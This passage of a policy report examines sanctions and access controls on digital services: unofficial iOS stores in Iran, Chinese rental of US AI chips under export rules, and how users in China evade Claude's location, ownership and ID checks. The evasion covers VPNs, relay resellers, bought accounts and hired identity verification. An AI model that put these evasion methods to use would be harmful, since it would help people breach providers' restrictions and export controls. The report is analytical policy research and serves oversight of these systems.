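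| Apps in the catalogue | 558 | 1,323 | 221 |
| Free apps also in Apple's store | 236 | 800 | 49 |
| Paid apps also in Apple's store | 68 | 195 | 74 |
| Apps not in Apple's store | 254 | 328 | 98 |
| Cracked apps (also counted above) | 65 | 99 | 18 |
| Share not updated during the study | 80% | 79% | 59% |
| Approximate price for three months | $2.00 | $3.60 | $2.00 |

Many apps appear in more than one store, so the columns add up to more than 1,767. The dollar prices use the study's exchange rate of 1.5 million rials to the dollar.

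These stores supply many of the apps people need for daily life. Of the 45 apps that all three carried, 68% were for banking or other finance, and two were Iranian navigation apps. The most popular downloads included Snapp, which people use to order taxis and food, and the shopping site Digikala. The two stores that publish figures had recorded about 38 million downloads in total, 2.4 million of them during the study. Unlike Apple, which screens out people in Iran, the stores require anyone joining to have an Iranian phone number, means of payment and internet address.

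Three Iranian companies got their apps into Apple's official store by disguising them. Each app looked like an ordinary video, browser or map program until it detected an Iranian internet address, and then it switched to the real service. Apple's reviewers missed these apps, which were made for Iranian users, even though its location checks had kept those users out.

The unofficial stores misuse accounts that Apple provides for testing apps or distributing them within a company. Apple often detects and revokes these accounts, and the apps installed through them stop working. The stores soon resume business with newly bought accounts and ask their customers to download everything again. Customers may lose notes, photographs or other data that an app kept only on the phone.

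Some of the software is also less safe than Apple's version. Khanlari and Rahmati compared the files of 530 apps with the originals, and 360 contained at least one cracking tool or other sign of piracy. They showed that the most common tool, found in 186 apps, can change how a program behaves while it runs and could be used to capture passwords. They did not show that anyone had used it to steal passwords. Some altered apps contacted advertising and analytics companies that the originals did not, but the alterations did not cause apps to send more data without encryption.

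Old software may be a more ordinary danger, because it can keep security flaws that its developers fixed long ago. Among the apps in Store B that received no updates during the study, more than half were over 13 months behind the App Store version, and a tenth were over four years behind.

Khanlari and Rahmati estimate that developers lost at most $5.26 million in sales through two of the stores. They reach this upper limit by assuming that everyone who downloaded a paid app would otherwise have bought it at the American price. Studies of pirated music, films and games suggest that only 10% to 40% of pirated copies replace a sale, which would reduce the loss to between $0.53 million and $2.1 million. Even this range may be too high, because those studies covered people who could have bought the product legally, whereas most Iranians could not open an Apple account or use an international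 card. The estimate leaves out lost subscriptions to cracked apps, but Iranians faced the same barriers to buying those.

If Apple opened accounts to Iranians, the unofficial stores would lose some customers but probably not all. Free apps already in Apple's store make up 60% of Store B's catalogue, 42% of Store A's and 22% of Store C's. People would still need somewhere to get their bank's app, because financial sanctions keep Iranian banks out of Apple's store. Many would still want cracked apps, since they would have no easy way to pay for the originals.

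### Is blocking everyone worth it?

Blocking a whole country often makes financial sense for a single company. Suppose a legal review of an Iranian service costs $50,000 and each customer would pay $10 a month. The company would need more than 400 customers for a full year to cover the review, not counting the cost of screening them and collecting their payments. A free service may earn nothing. Blocking Iranian internet addresses costs very little and removes most of the legal risk.

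It is less clear how large that risk is for lawful services. Ablove and colleagues found no case in which US authorities had punished a company for providing a free online service in Cuba. OFAC did penalize Exodus, whose wallet software was free, but that case involved digital assets and staff who recommended VPNs, so it is weak evidence of how OFAC would treat a free translation site. A cautious lawyer might still conclude that a company can be penalized even if its product is free.

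Blocking does little harm to the company that decides on it, but it harms users and the US government. *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (Center for Human Rights in Iran, 2021) warns that users turn to domestic services that the state can monitor. Others turn to unofficial tools that may be unsafe. Blocking also works against the US government's policy of getting more information to people in these countries. The government spent more than $47 million over three fiscal years on broadcasting to Cuba while American websites were blocking Cuban readers.

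A block also leaves the provider with less information. Apple can't see who uses an app from an unofficial store, and it can't update the app or warn its users about a flaw. The block doesn't reliably keep the software from sanctioned people either, because an official in Tehran can presumably join one of these stores as easily as a student can. If these users had official accounts, Apple could at least compare their names with the SDN List, though some would give false names.

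Clearer legal protection might change companies' decisions to block these users. Jafarbeklou proposes that OFAC send large technology companies letters promising not to penalize them for offering free scientific and development tools to Iranians. The letters would ease the fear of penalties, but they wouldn't bring in revenue or make Iranian payments possible. Ablove and colleagues suggest that companies put their free services on a separate domain that stays open to embargoed countries, so that they need to restrict only their paid services. That would work best for companies whose free and paid products don't share accounts.

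A company that still prefers to block everyone could at least tell them why. Amazon's content delivery network has two refusal pages that differ by one phrase. Visitors learn from one that the site blocks their country, and from the other only that it blocked the request. Choosing the first takes almost no effort and would let people in Cuba know that neither their connection nor their government caused the block.

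## Cloud computing: rented servers and the proposed identity rule

Blocking internet addresses does little to stop a Chinese institute from renting American servers through a local reseller, or to stop fraudsters from opening accounts in other people's names. Cloud companies face both problems, and until recently American law allowed much of what the institute wanted to do.

### What the provider sees

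Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computers by the hour. A new customer typically gives a name, an email address and a payment card, chooses a type of machine, and can run programs within minutes. The provider knows which processors the customer rented, where they are and for how long, because it bills for them. It can also log the internet addresses from which people manage the account and measure how much data goes in and out.

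A cloud provider usually doesn't look at what customers run on its servers. Customers keep medical records and bank transactions there, and they would leave a provider that read them. So the provider can tell that an account kept 64 AI chips busy for three weeks, but it can't tell from the bill whether the customer was training a chatbot or a weather model.

The provider also can't see who its customers' customers are, much as Microsoft often couldn't see who was buying from its resellers. AI models can involve another intermediary, since customers can buy Claude, for instance, through cloud platforms instead of from Anthropic.

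### Chinese organisations and rented chips

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to ship Nvidia's most powerful AI chips to China. The following March, the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, was renting time on Nvidia A100 chips that it could not buy. One Shanghai cloud company charged $10 an hour for eight of them.

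In August 2024, Reuters reviewed more than 50 tenders that Chinese institutions had published over the previous year and found that at least 11 organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named AWS as the provider but dealt with Chinese intermediaries rather than AWS itself. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS services because the Chinese provider Alibaba could not supply enough computing power, but the lab told Reuters it had not gone ahead.

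AWS replied that it complied with all applicable US laws, including trade laws. That may well have been true, because the licence requirement covered shipping chips to China and nobody had shipped any. The sums were also small. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, $28,000 would pay for eight chips for about five weeks, which is enough for a university project but far too little to train a frontier model.

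Later deals were far bigger. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its newest generation, through a chain of sales. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a server maker in California, which sold the finished servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. INF Tech, a company in Shanghai, then rented the servers, while the chips stayed in Indonesia.

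By 2026, renting out remote access to advanced chips was an established business. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) describes data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East that rented such chips to customers in places where the chips could not be sent without a licence. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August a US agency was trying to find out how Chinese AI firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

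Smuggling is a separate problem from server rental, but a chip seller may have trouble telling them apart, since in both cases the order comes from a data-centre company in a third country. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that US policymakers were examining Megaspeed, a company linked to $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia. Some of those chips may have gone to China.

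### Is remote use an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of "items", meaning goods, software and technology. Well before that law, BIS had issued three advisory opinions on how its rules applied to cloud computing.

In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that a company supplying computing capacity over a network was not exporting, because it did not send the user any controlled goods, software or technology. In 2011 BIS said that a cloud provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, and so did not need licences merely because foreign employees might see controlled data while maintaining the system. In a 2014 opinion, it applied similar reasoning to software that customers used on the provider's servers without downloading it.

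The distinction depends on what crosses the border. If an engineer in Beijing runs a calculation on a chip in Kuala Lumpur, data goes to Malaysia and an answer comes back, but the chip doesn't move. If the engineer instead opens a controlled blueprint stored on the same machine, a copy arrives in Beijing, and that can be an export. Freshfields warns data-centre companies about the second case.

By the same reasoning, export controls would not cover most use of an AI model through an API, because the customer receives the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Commerce Department nevertheless relied on export controls in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

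Even under the old opinions, providers could not entirely ignore their customers' purposes. BIS has determined that US persons who help train an AI model may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation headquartered in an arms-embargoed country (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). But a cloud provider rarely knows what a customer is training.

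Sanctions are also broader than export controls here, because they cover services. An American provider that rents a server to someone on the SDN List can break the law even though it exports no item.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access as well as exports. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The law firm noted that BIS still did not regard providing cloud computing as an export.

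The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, over a network, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. It also requires at least negligence about whether that access is occurring. The INF Tech arrangement seems to fit the definition, because a company in Shanghai was using American chips in Indonesia.

Passing the bill would not in itself make such a rental illegal, because BIS would still have to write rules naming the chips, places and uses it wanted to restrict. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* adds that the government would first have to determine that using the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Many cloud customers would therefore notice no change unless BIS wrote very broad rules.

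Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), supports the idea but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. That could matter because a seller might describe a rental as some other kind of service.

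An earlier version of the bill stalled in the Senate after the House took it up in 2024. By the end of July 2026, the Senate had not yet voted on the new version. Freshfields gave it a "meaningful chance" of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

### The November 2026 chip rule

BIS found a way to restrict rentals without the new law. Its November licence rule, described above, regulates the shipment of chips to data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies, rather than the rental of those chips. The rule applies only if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide such companies with more than a set amount of computing.

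BIS measures computing power in "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so reaching the threshold takes about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the faster B200s. The chips INF Tech rented in Indonesia would total roughly seven times the threshold. A university renting eight H100s would be far below it unless the same data centre had many other Chinese customers.

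Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. The rule also applies if an operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese companies. However, Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. It is not yet clear how much separation BIS will accept. BIS is taking public comments on the threshold until January 19, 2027.

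Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company that needs to keep buying American chips but a much weaker one to a company that has all it needs.

BIS also now generally requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on. Many buyers with American headquarters are exempt.

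The legality of the older rentals has also become less certain. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) describes guidance in which BIS focused on where a buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters, but told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had. The November rule includes further statements, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, about past deployments for Chinese companies.

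The rule requires chip exporters and data centres to find out who owns and controls their customers. The ownership data they use may be weeks out of date, as Apple's was for Okko, and a customer can rent chips on behalf of another company that does not appear in its ownership records.

BIS had already required buyers in China to do similar checks. In January 2026 it changed its licensing policy on certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One condition, set out in the Federal Register, is that the final recipient use rigorous KYC procedures to prevent remote access by prohibited parties. A Chinese data-centre company would have to turn away Chinese organisations on an American list. It has little commercial reason to do so, and BIS would struggle to check from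 Washington.

### Funnull

Funnull, a company in the Philippines, supplied internet infrastructure to fraudulent investment websites. It rented internet addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and passed them on to the sites' operators. A visitor to a fake trading platform might therefore connect to an ordinary American cloud address. Other companies could not easily block those addresses because legitimate websites used the same clouds.

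The security company Silent Push called this "infrastructure laundering" in January 2025. It had counted more than 1,200 addresses that Funnull had rented from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. Almost all were out of use by the time Silent Push published, but Funnull kept acquiring new ones every few weeks. Amazon told the security journalist Brian Krebs that it already knew about the addresses and had suspended all the linked accounts it could find. It said the account holders had got the servers by fraud and never paid for them.

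Amazon's reply suggests that the provider was a victim as well as a supplier, and had good reason to close the accounts. It also suggests why closing them wasn't enough. If Funnull could open another account with false details, it lost only a few addresses and some time with each suspension.

On May 29, 2025, OFAC put Funnull and its administrator, Chinese national Liu Lizhi, on the SDN List. The US Treasury linked the company to most of the virtual-currency investment scam sites that victims had reported to the FBI, and to more than $200 million in American losses. The FBI published technical details the same day so that other companies could recognize Funnull's network, which it connected to more than 332,000 domains.

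American companies could no longer legally deal with Funnull, and they had a name to screen for. Yet in July, more than a month later, Krebs reported in *Big Tech's Mixed Response to U.S. Treasury Sanctions* that Liu still had accounts at several American platforms, including Facebook, GitHub, PayPal and X. These were established accounts rather than servers rented the week before under someone else's name.

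The two failures have different remedies. Platforms could have found at least some of Liu's accounts by checking their existing customers against the new listing, including its aliases. Apple ran that kind of check on the day OFAC listed SIS, but its software missed the match. For the rented servers, a list of sanctioned names was little help if the accounts were under false names. Providers needed either to verify identities or to recognize how Funnull used its addresses.

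### The proposal to verify foreign customers

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, Donald Trump signed an order directing the Commerce Department to propose rules that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The concern was hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and disappeared before investigators could identify them.

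The Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024. It would have required cloud providers to have a written programme for identifying customers, much like a bank's. Providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, payment source, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. For companies, they would also have had to identify the beneficial owners, meaning people with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership. The rule would also have covered customers using free trials.

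Foreign resellers would have had to run similar programmes, and American providers would have had to stop dealing with those that didn't. Providers would have certified their programmes to Commerce every year. Commerce could have ordered them to restrict accounts from a particular country or person with a record of malicious activity.

The draft also included a reporting duty from President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Providers would have had to notify Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

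Cloud and internet companies objected that they would have to check every customer to find out who was foreign. Someone in Ohio who rented a small server for a hobby might have to produce identity documents, and the provider would have to protect a large store of these documents from thieves. The companies also argued that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries, and that serious criminals would use stolen identities anyway.

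Verification can still be of some use, though the last objection is strong for a group like Funnull. A fraudster who needs a new stolen passport and a matching payment card for each account will probably open fewer accounts than one who needs only an email address. The burden on lawful customers is harder to justify when they rent a $5 server than when they rent a thousand AI chips, yet the draft rule covered both. It did offer an exemption to providers that ran an approved programme for detecting and deterring abuse, so a company could have relied more on monitoring account activity and less on collecting documents.

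The rule would not have stopped the purchases in the Chinese tenders, because it would have required verifying customers rather than banning them. Shenzhen University could have given its true name and passed. The government would still have learned more about who was renting the chips, and resellers would have had to keep records.

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the basis for the duty to report large training runs. The 2021 order survived, but at the end of 2026 Commerce had still not finalized the proposed general identity rule.

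### Stricter checks on buyers

Avellar and Grunewald propose several checks that the government could introduce in about a year. Chip sellers would investigate high-risk buyers more thoroughly, using commercial databases to trace their owners, and independent auditors would review the work. For cloud providers, the most relevant proposals are to compare each customer's stated purpose with its line of business and to audit how much computing the customer uses.

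An auditor would estimate the computing from the provider's own records:

total operations = peak operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds × number of chips

A customer that rents 1,000 chips for 30 days can perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations if each chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and runs at 40% of capacity. The auditor can calculate this without reading the customer's data.

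A customer can get around the calculation by dividing the work among providers. If the reporting threshold were 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, the same customer could rent 250 chips from each of four providers and stay at about half the threshold with each. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge this and say that providers would probably need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Splitting one large training run among four clouds is technically awkward, but many smaller jobs are easy to spread across them.

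They also acknowledge that ownership databases may be incomplete or out of date. A front company can have a plausible business that explains why it needs so many chips, so they rate comparing a customer's purpose with its business as low in effectiveness, and both ownership checks and computing audits as medium. They warn that some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing, in which case a high threshold would miss them.

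Deceiving an inspector is harder than lying on a form, but people still try. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during an inspection.

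Another proposal would check where chips are with the reply-time test used for internet addresses, by timing their replies to signals from trusted servers. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. Such checks could help find smuggled hardware, and Avellar and Grunewald rate the reply-time method highly. But they would not detect a company in Shanghai renting a chip in Jakarta, because the chip would be where its owner says it is.

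Proposals with wider aims have the same problem with thresholds. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose KYC checks on buyers of computing power as part of a plan that would let governments halt dangerous AI training anywhere. They acknowledge that any fixed limit soon becomes outdated, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. They suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, but each time it was lowered, the checks would cover more ordinary customers.

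Avellar and Grunewald defend their proposals mainly by arguing that a check can be useful if it makes evasion harder, even if evasion is still possible. This argument is most convincing for very large rentals. A front company that wants 2,000 chips needs tens of millions of dollars and a believable reason for spending them, and only a limited number of data centres can supply it. Somebody who wants eight chips for five weeks can go to almost any provider, and under most of these proposals nobody would ask who they were working for.

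## Claude in China: access rules and the resale market

A programmer in Shanghai who wants a frontier model to write code only has to send requests to the American servers already running it, and doesn't need to rent chips. OpenAI and Anthropic try to refuse requests from China, mostly under their own rules, because the United States has no general embargo on China. A person who gets around those rules usually breaches a contract rather than a sanctions law.

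OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that Alibaba responded by inviting affected developers to switch to its Qwen-plus model, offering low prices and free tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies measure and charge for use. ChatGPT was also unavailable in China, though the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that some people there reached it through VPNs.

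In 2026, people in China could still generally keep a ChatGPT account if they had a VPN, a foreign phone number and an international payment method, according to the WIRED report *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Anthropic was stricter. It banned accounts it suspected people in China of controlling, and users who had taken the same precautions often reported losing access to Claude without warning.

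### Phone numbers, bank cards and owners

Anthropic opened Claude to the public in July 2023, but only in the United States and Britain. It has since added many countries but never mainland China (Yuan Xinyue, 2026, *Claude封号简史*, "A Short History of Claude Bans"). To register, a customer needs a foreign phone number, an overseas bank card and a billing address that matches the card. People in China could buy or borrow all of these, so Anthropic also monitored account activity after registration.

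By August 2024, members of a Chinese programmers' forum were sharing a template for appealing against a ban, with advice on how to explain an unusual login in English. Others shared theories about which internet addresses, time zones and languages helped users avoid bans. One user wrote to Claude only in English at first, then switched to Chinese after a while without a ban. The user lost the account more than a year after registering because Anthropic's system had concluded that its owner was under 18.

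These checks did little to stop Chinese companies with offices abroad. A subsidiary in Singapore could honestly give a Singapore address, phone number and bank card. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) changed the company's rules to bar organisations controlled from unsupported countries, wherever they operate. This includes any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of what their staff want. It also worried that they would use Claude's answers to train competing models.

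Unlike OFAC's ownership rule, Anthropic's numerical test would not cover a joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned, although its broader wording about control might. Anthropic also doesn't explain in its announcement how to count indirect holdings. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a firm in Singapore. Under OFAC's method, Anthropic's rule would cover the Singapore firm. If Anthropic instead multiplied the two stakes to get 36%, its rule might not apply.

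Customers also had to tell Anthropic who owned them, or Anthropic had to find out. Ownership is especially difficult to establish when a customer buys Claude through a cloud platform, because the platform signs the contract and sends the bill. Tom's Hardware pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic had not explained how it would apply the rule to cloud resellers.

### Photo ID and a selfie

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* (Osawa) describes the checks as a threat to the Chinese start-ups and large technology companies that had been quietly getting around the rules. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) calls Claude the first major consumer AI service to check identity this thoroughly.

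The selfie is meant to show that the document belongs to the person holding it, so that a borrowed passport can't be used as easily as a borrowed phone number. However, Anthropic asks for ID only when a customer wants certain uses or the account looks suspicious, so other customers may never face the check. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, mentions in her acknowledgements that she could still use Claude in mainland China through a VPN server in Singapore and had not triggered the check. Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026, and Qian suspects that Chinese users account for some of it.

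When Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5, in early June, Chinese social media immediately filled with posts from people who had tried it. By then the ID check had been running for about two months. The posts show that some people still had access, but not how many had lost it.

A passport is also poor evidence of eligibility under Anthropic's rules, because it shows nationality and the rules concern location and ownership. A Chinese citizen who lives in Toronto and works for a Canadian company is a permitted customer, but a Canadian citizen who lives in Shanghai is not.

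### Ant, ByteDance and a working Sunday

Ant Financial, the Chinese payments company, had given employees corporate Claude accounts, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* reports that, by their account, staff reached Claude through Ant's internal network, which was connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, did not provide access itself, but five employees said that in 2026 it began letting engineers claim personal Claude subscriptions as expenses, and that the engineers used VPNs.

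Anthropic could in principle have found Ant's accounts by asking who owned the Singapore entity. That question would not have identified ByteDance's engineers, because they used personal subscriptions and their employer appeared only on expense claims that Anthropic never saw. To catch them, Anthropic had to work out that they were in China.

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds that Chinese firms had also reached Claude through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. The firms breached Anthropic's terms but did not break the law. Anthropic responded by closing accounts and expanding its detection, including checks of time zones. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) dates these reports to the beginning of July.

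By September the detection methods seemed to have become quite inventive. Leiphone's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*, an exclusive about a "wave of Claude bans" at the Chinese operations of AWS and Microsoft, reported that one account registered in Singapore was detected through its activity on Sunday, September 20. That was an ordinary weekend day in Singapore, but people in China had to work to make up for time off at the Mid-Autumn Festival.

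Working on one Sunday is weak evidence, since people in Singapore sometimes do that too. Suppose that 1,000 Singapore companies have Claude accounts and that staff in China secretly use 50 of them. On a Sunday that is a make-up workday in China, 80% of those 50 accounts are unusually busy, and so are 5% of the other 950. Anthropic would then have about 88 suspicious accounts, 40 of them used from China and 48 not. If it suspended only accounts that also failed a second test with the same error rates, it would catch 32 of the accounts used from China and wrongly suspend two or three others. This estimate assumes that the two tests are independent, but someone in Singapore who works for a Chinese client might fail both for the same innocent reason.

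The bans at AWS and Microsoft also show that the location rule applies to employees in China even when their company's ownership is not a problem. Both companies are American, and both sell access to Claude or other frontier models.

### Suspensions in autumn 2026

VPN users in Hong Kong, where Anthropic does not offer Claude either, and in Russia reported suspensions that autumn. Jin (2026), in *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* ("Anthropic is blocking Claude accounts en masse over VPNs"), noted on October 3 that the company had not announced any change of policy. The users blamed their VPNs and may have been right, but a suspended customer usually can't see which signal led to the decision, and it could as easily have been a bank card or a time zone.

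Later that month, some users lost their accounts after completing an ID check with a Russian passport, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. If that person lived there, the suspension looks like over-blocking. Anthropic said it used the checks for security and compliance, but did not confirm that nationality had caused the suspensions or answer the individual complaints.

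Anthropic's updated policy, which took effect on November 12, makes eligibility depend on where users are and who controls their companies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Some people who had verified themselves with Chinese passports reported losing their accounts, while others reported keeping them. This suggests that Anthropic was not banning everyone with a Chinese passport. It may have treated the passport as one sign of location among several.

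Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts worldwide in the first half of 2026. Yuan reports that the company received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one appeal in nine. The share of mistakes among all the bans is probably lower, because innocent people are more likely to appeal than a merchant who registered a thousand accounts. Some successful appeals also came from people whom Anthropic meant to exclude, since users in China had been swapping appeal letters for two years and some had recovered old accounts.

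Meanwhile, Anthropic added a Claude interface in simplified and traditional Chinese, and its payment page began to accept UnionPay, China's main card network, and China as a billing region. Anthropic more likely wanted to serve Chinese speakers in permitted countries, many of whom keep a bank account in China, than to lure users in and ban them, as users joked.

### A market of separate trades

People in China who don't want to maintain an account can use a relay service, known there as a "transfer station". The relay has a server outside China and a pool of accounts with Anthropic or another provider. Customers send their requests to the relay, which forwards them through one of its accounts and returns the answers. They pay in yuan with a Chinese payment app and don't need a VPN or a foreign card. Anthropic sees the relay's account and IP address instead of the customer's.

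Resellers operate fairly openly. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district told The Information that six of its about 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

Few operators do all the work themselves. Qian describes merchants who register or acquire accounts in bulk, services that receive verification messages on foreign phone numbers, and engineers who study Anthropic's software to see when its detection changes. Other sellers supply bank cards or internet addresses. The relay operator combines these inputs and deals with customers, who include individual programmers, companies, app makers and smaller resellers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* also lists identity brokers and payment processors as separate trades. The public page for one popular relay program named 26 commercial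 sponsors, of which 15 sold access to models, seven sold residential proxies and two sold accounts.

This division of labour makes the market hard to close. If Anthropic suspends all of a relay's accounts, the account merchants still have others to sell and the customers still want Claude. Qian estimates that a replacement can be running within hours.

### Why it is so cheap

Relays commonly charge one yuan, or about 14 cents, for tokens that cost a dollar at the official rate. Qian puts the usual range at 10% to 30% of the official price, with a few sellers as low as 5%. By contrast, smuggled goods usually cost more than legal ones, because somebody has to be paid for the risk.

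Several sources of cheap access help explain the difference. Anthropic has given new API accounts $5 of free credit, and account merchants register many accounts to collect it. Some sellers buy at discounts meant for companies or universities, and others resell customers' unused quota. Relays also split a single $200 monthly subscription among several people. The fee is flat, so a heavy user can get far more usage from it than $200 would buy through the API.

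Other accounts are bought with stolen bank cards and cost the relay almost nothing. Qian could not establish what share of accounts these make up. Team Cymru, a company that studies internet threats, also concluded that account sellers exploit promotional offers, and thought that some might steal credentials.

These discounts have little to do with China's exclusion. A student in Shanghai who could lawfully buy Claude at full price might still prefer a relay that charges a seventh as much, so making Claude available in China would probably shrink the relay market but not end it.

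Qian reports that several Chinese developers say relays use cheap access to attract customers but make their real profit from the customers' data. The relay's server handles every prompt and answer in full. A programmer's exchanges can include a company's unpublished code, the model's attempts to fix it and the version that worked, all valuable for training another model. Datasets of Claude's reasoning circulate online with no clear origin. But Qian found no proof that relay operators systematically sell their logs, and she relied partly on informal conversations. Customers can't check whether their logs are sold, so some programmers have built private relays to keep their data away from strangers.

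Relay customers may also pay more than they expect from the listed price. Providers charge much less for text that they have recently processed for the same account, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. A relay that keeps switching accounts loses this discount, so its customers pay more for the repeated text. Some relays may also inflate the token count deliberately, though an outsider can hardly distinguish this from the effect of the lost discount.

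The ID check created a risk for people who have never used Claude. According to Qian, agents travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to find people who will complete the verification in person. This part of her account also rests on informal conversations and desk research, but there is a documented precedent in Worldcoin, which verified people by scanning their irises and gave rise to a black market where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. Someone who sells the use of their face and passport for a Claude account may later discover that a buyer has used them to open a fraudulent bank account.

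### Is it really Claude?

A relay can also save money by sending a customer's request to a cheaper model and labelling the answer "Claude". The customer may not notice on an easy task. Researchers at CISPA, a German institute for information security, audited 17 relays and found widespread substitution. In one case that Qian cites, a relay's version of Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 83.82% for the official version.

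*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper test that works for any model. The tester asks the official model for obscure numerical facts and keeps the questions it answers the same way every time. Some of those answers are wrong, which doesn't matter and can even help, because another model is unlikely to make the same mistake. The tester then puts the questions to the relay and counts how many answers differ.

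The official model sometimes answers the same question differently, so the test has to allow for that. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 224 test questions again, about three answers (1.3%) changed. The true rate could be higher, so they used a one-sided 99% upper confidence bound of about 4.4%, or ten questions out of 224. The test flags a relay if there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing that many mismatches at this rate. One relay had about 12 mismatches and passed. Two others were flagged, one with about 30 and the other with 98.

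In controlled trials the test caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a relay money or effort, and it never falsely accused the 16 genuine models. The researchers then tried it on relays that were open for business:

| Advertised model | Relays tested | Relays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 0 |
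| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 0 |

Six of the seven flags were for Claude. Opus was the most expensive model in the table, at $5 per million input tokens, and relays gain most by replacing expensive models. Seven platforms sold Opus in a cheaper and a more expensive version. The test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one.

Two of the four flags for Opus were close to the threshold, so the evidence against those relays is much weaker than against the one with mismatches on 48% of the questions. A flag shows only that the answers differ from the official model's. Fang and colleagues say that further evidence is needed to establish the cause, although substitution is the obvious explanation and the test held up when they changed instructions and settings. They did not choose the relays at random, so the table doesn't show that a quarter of the whole market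 is fraudulent.

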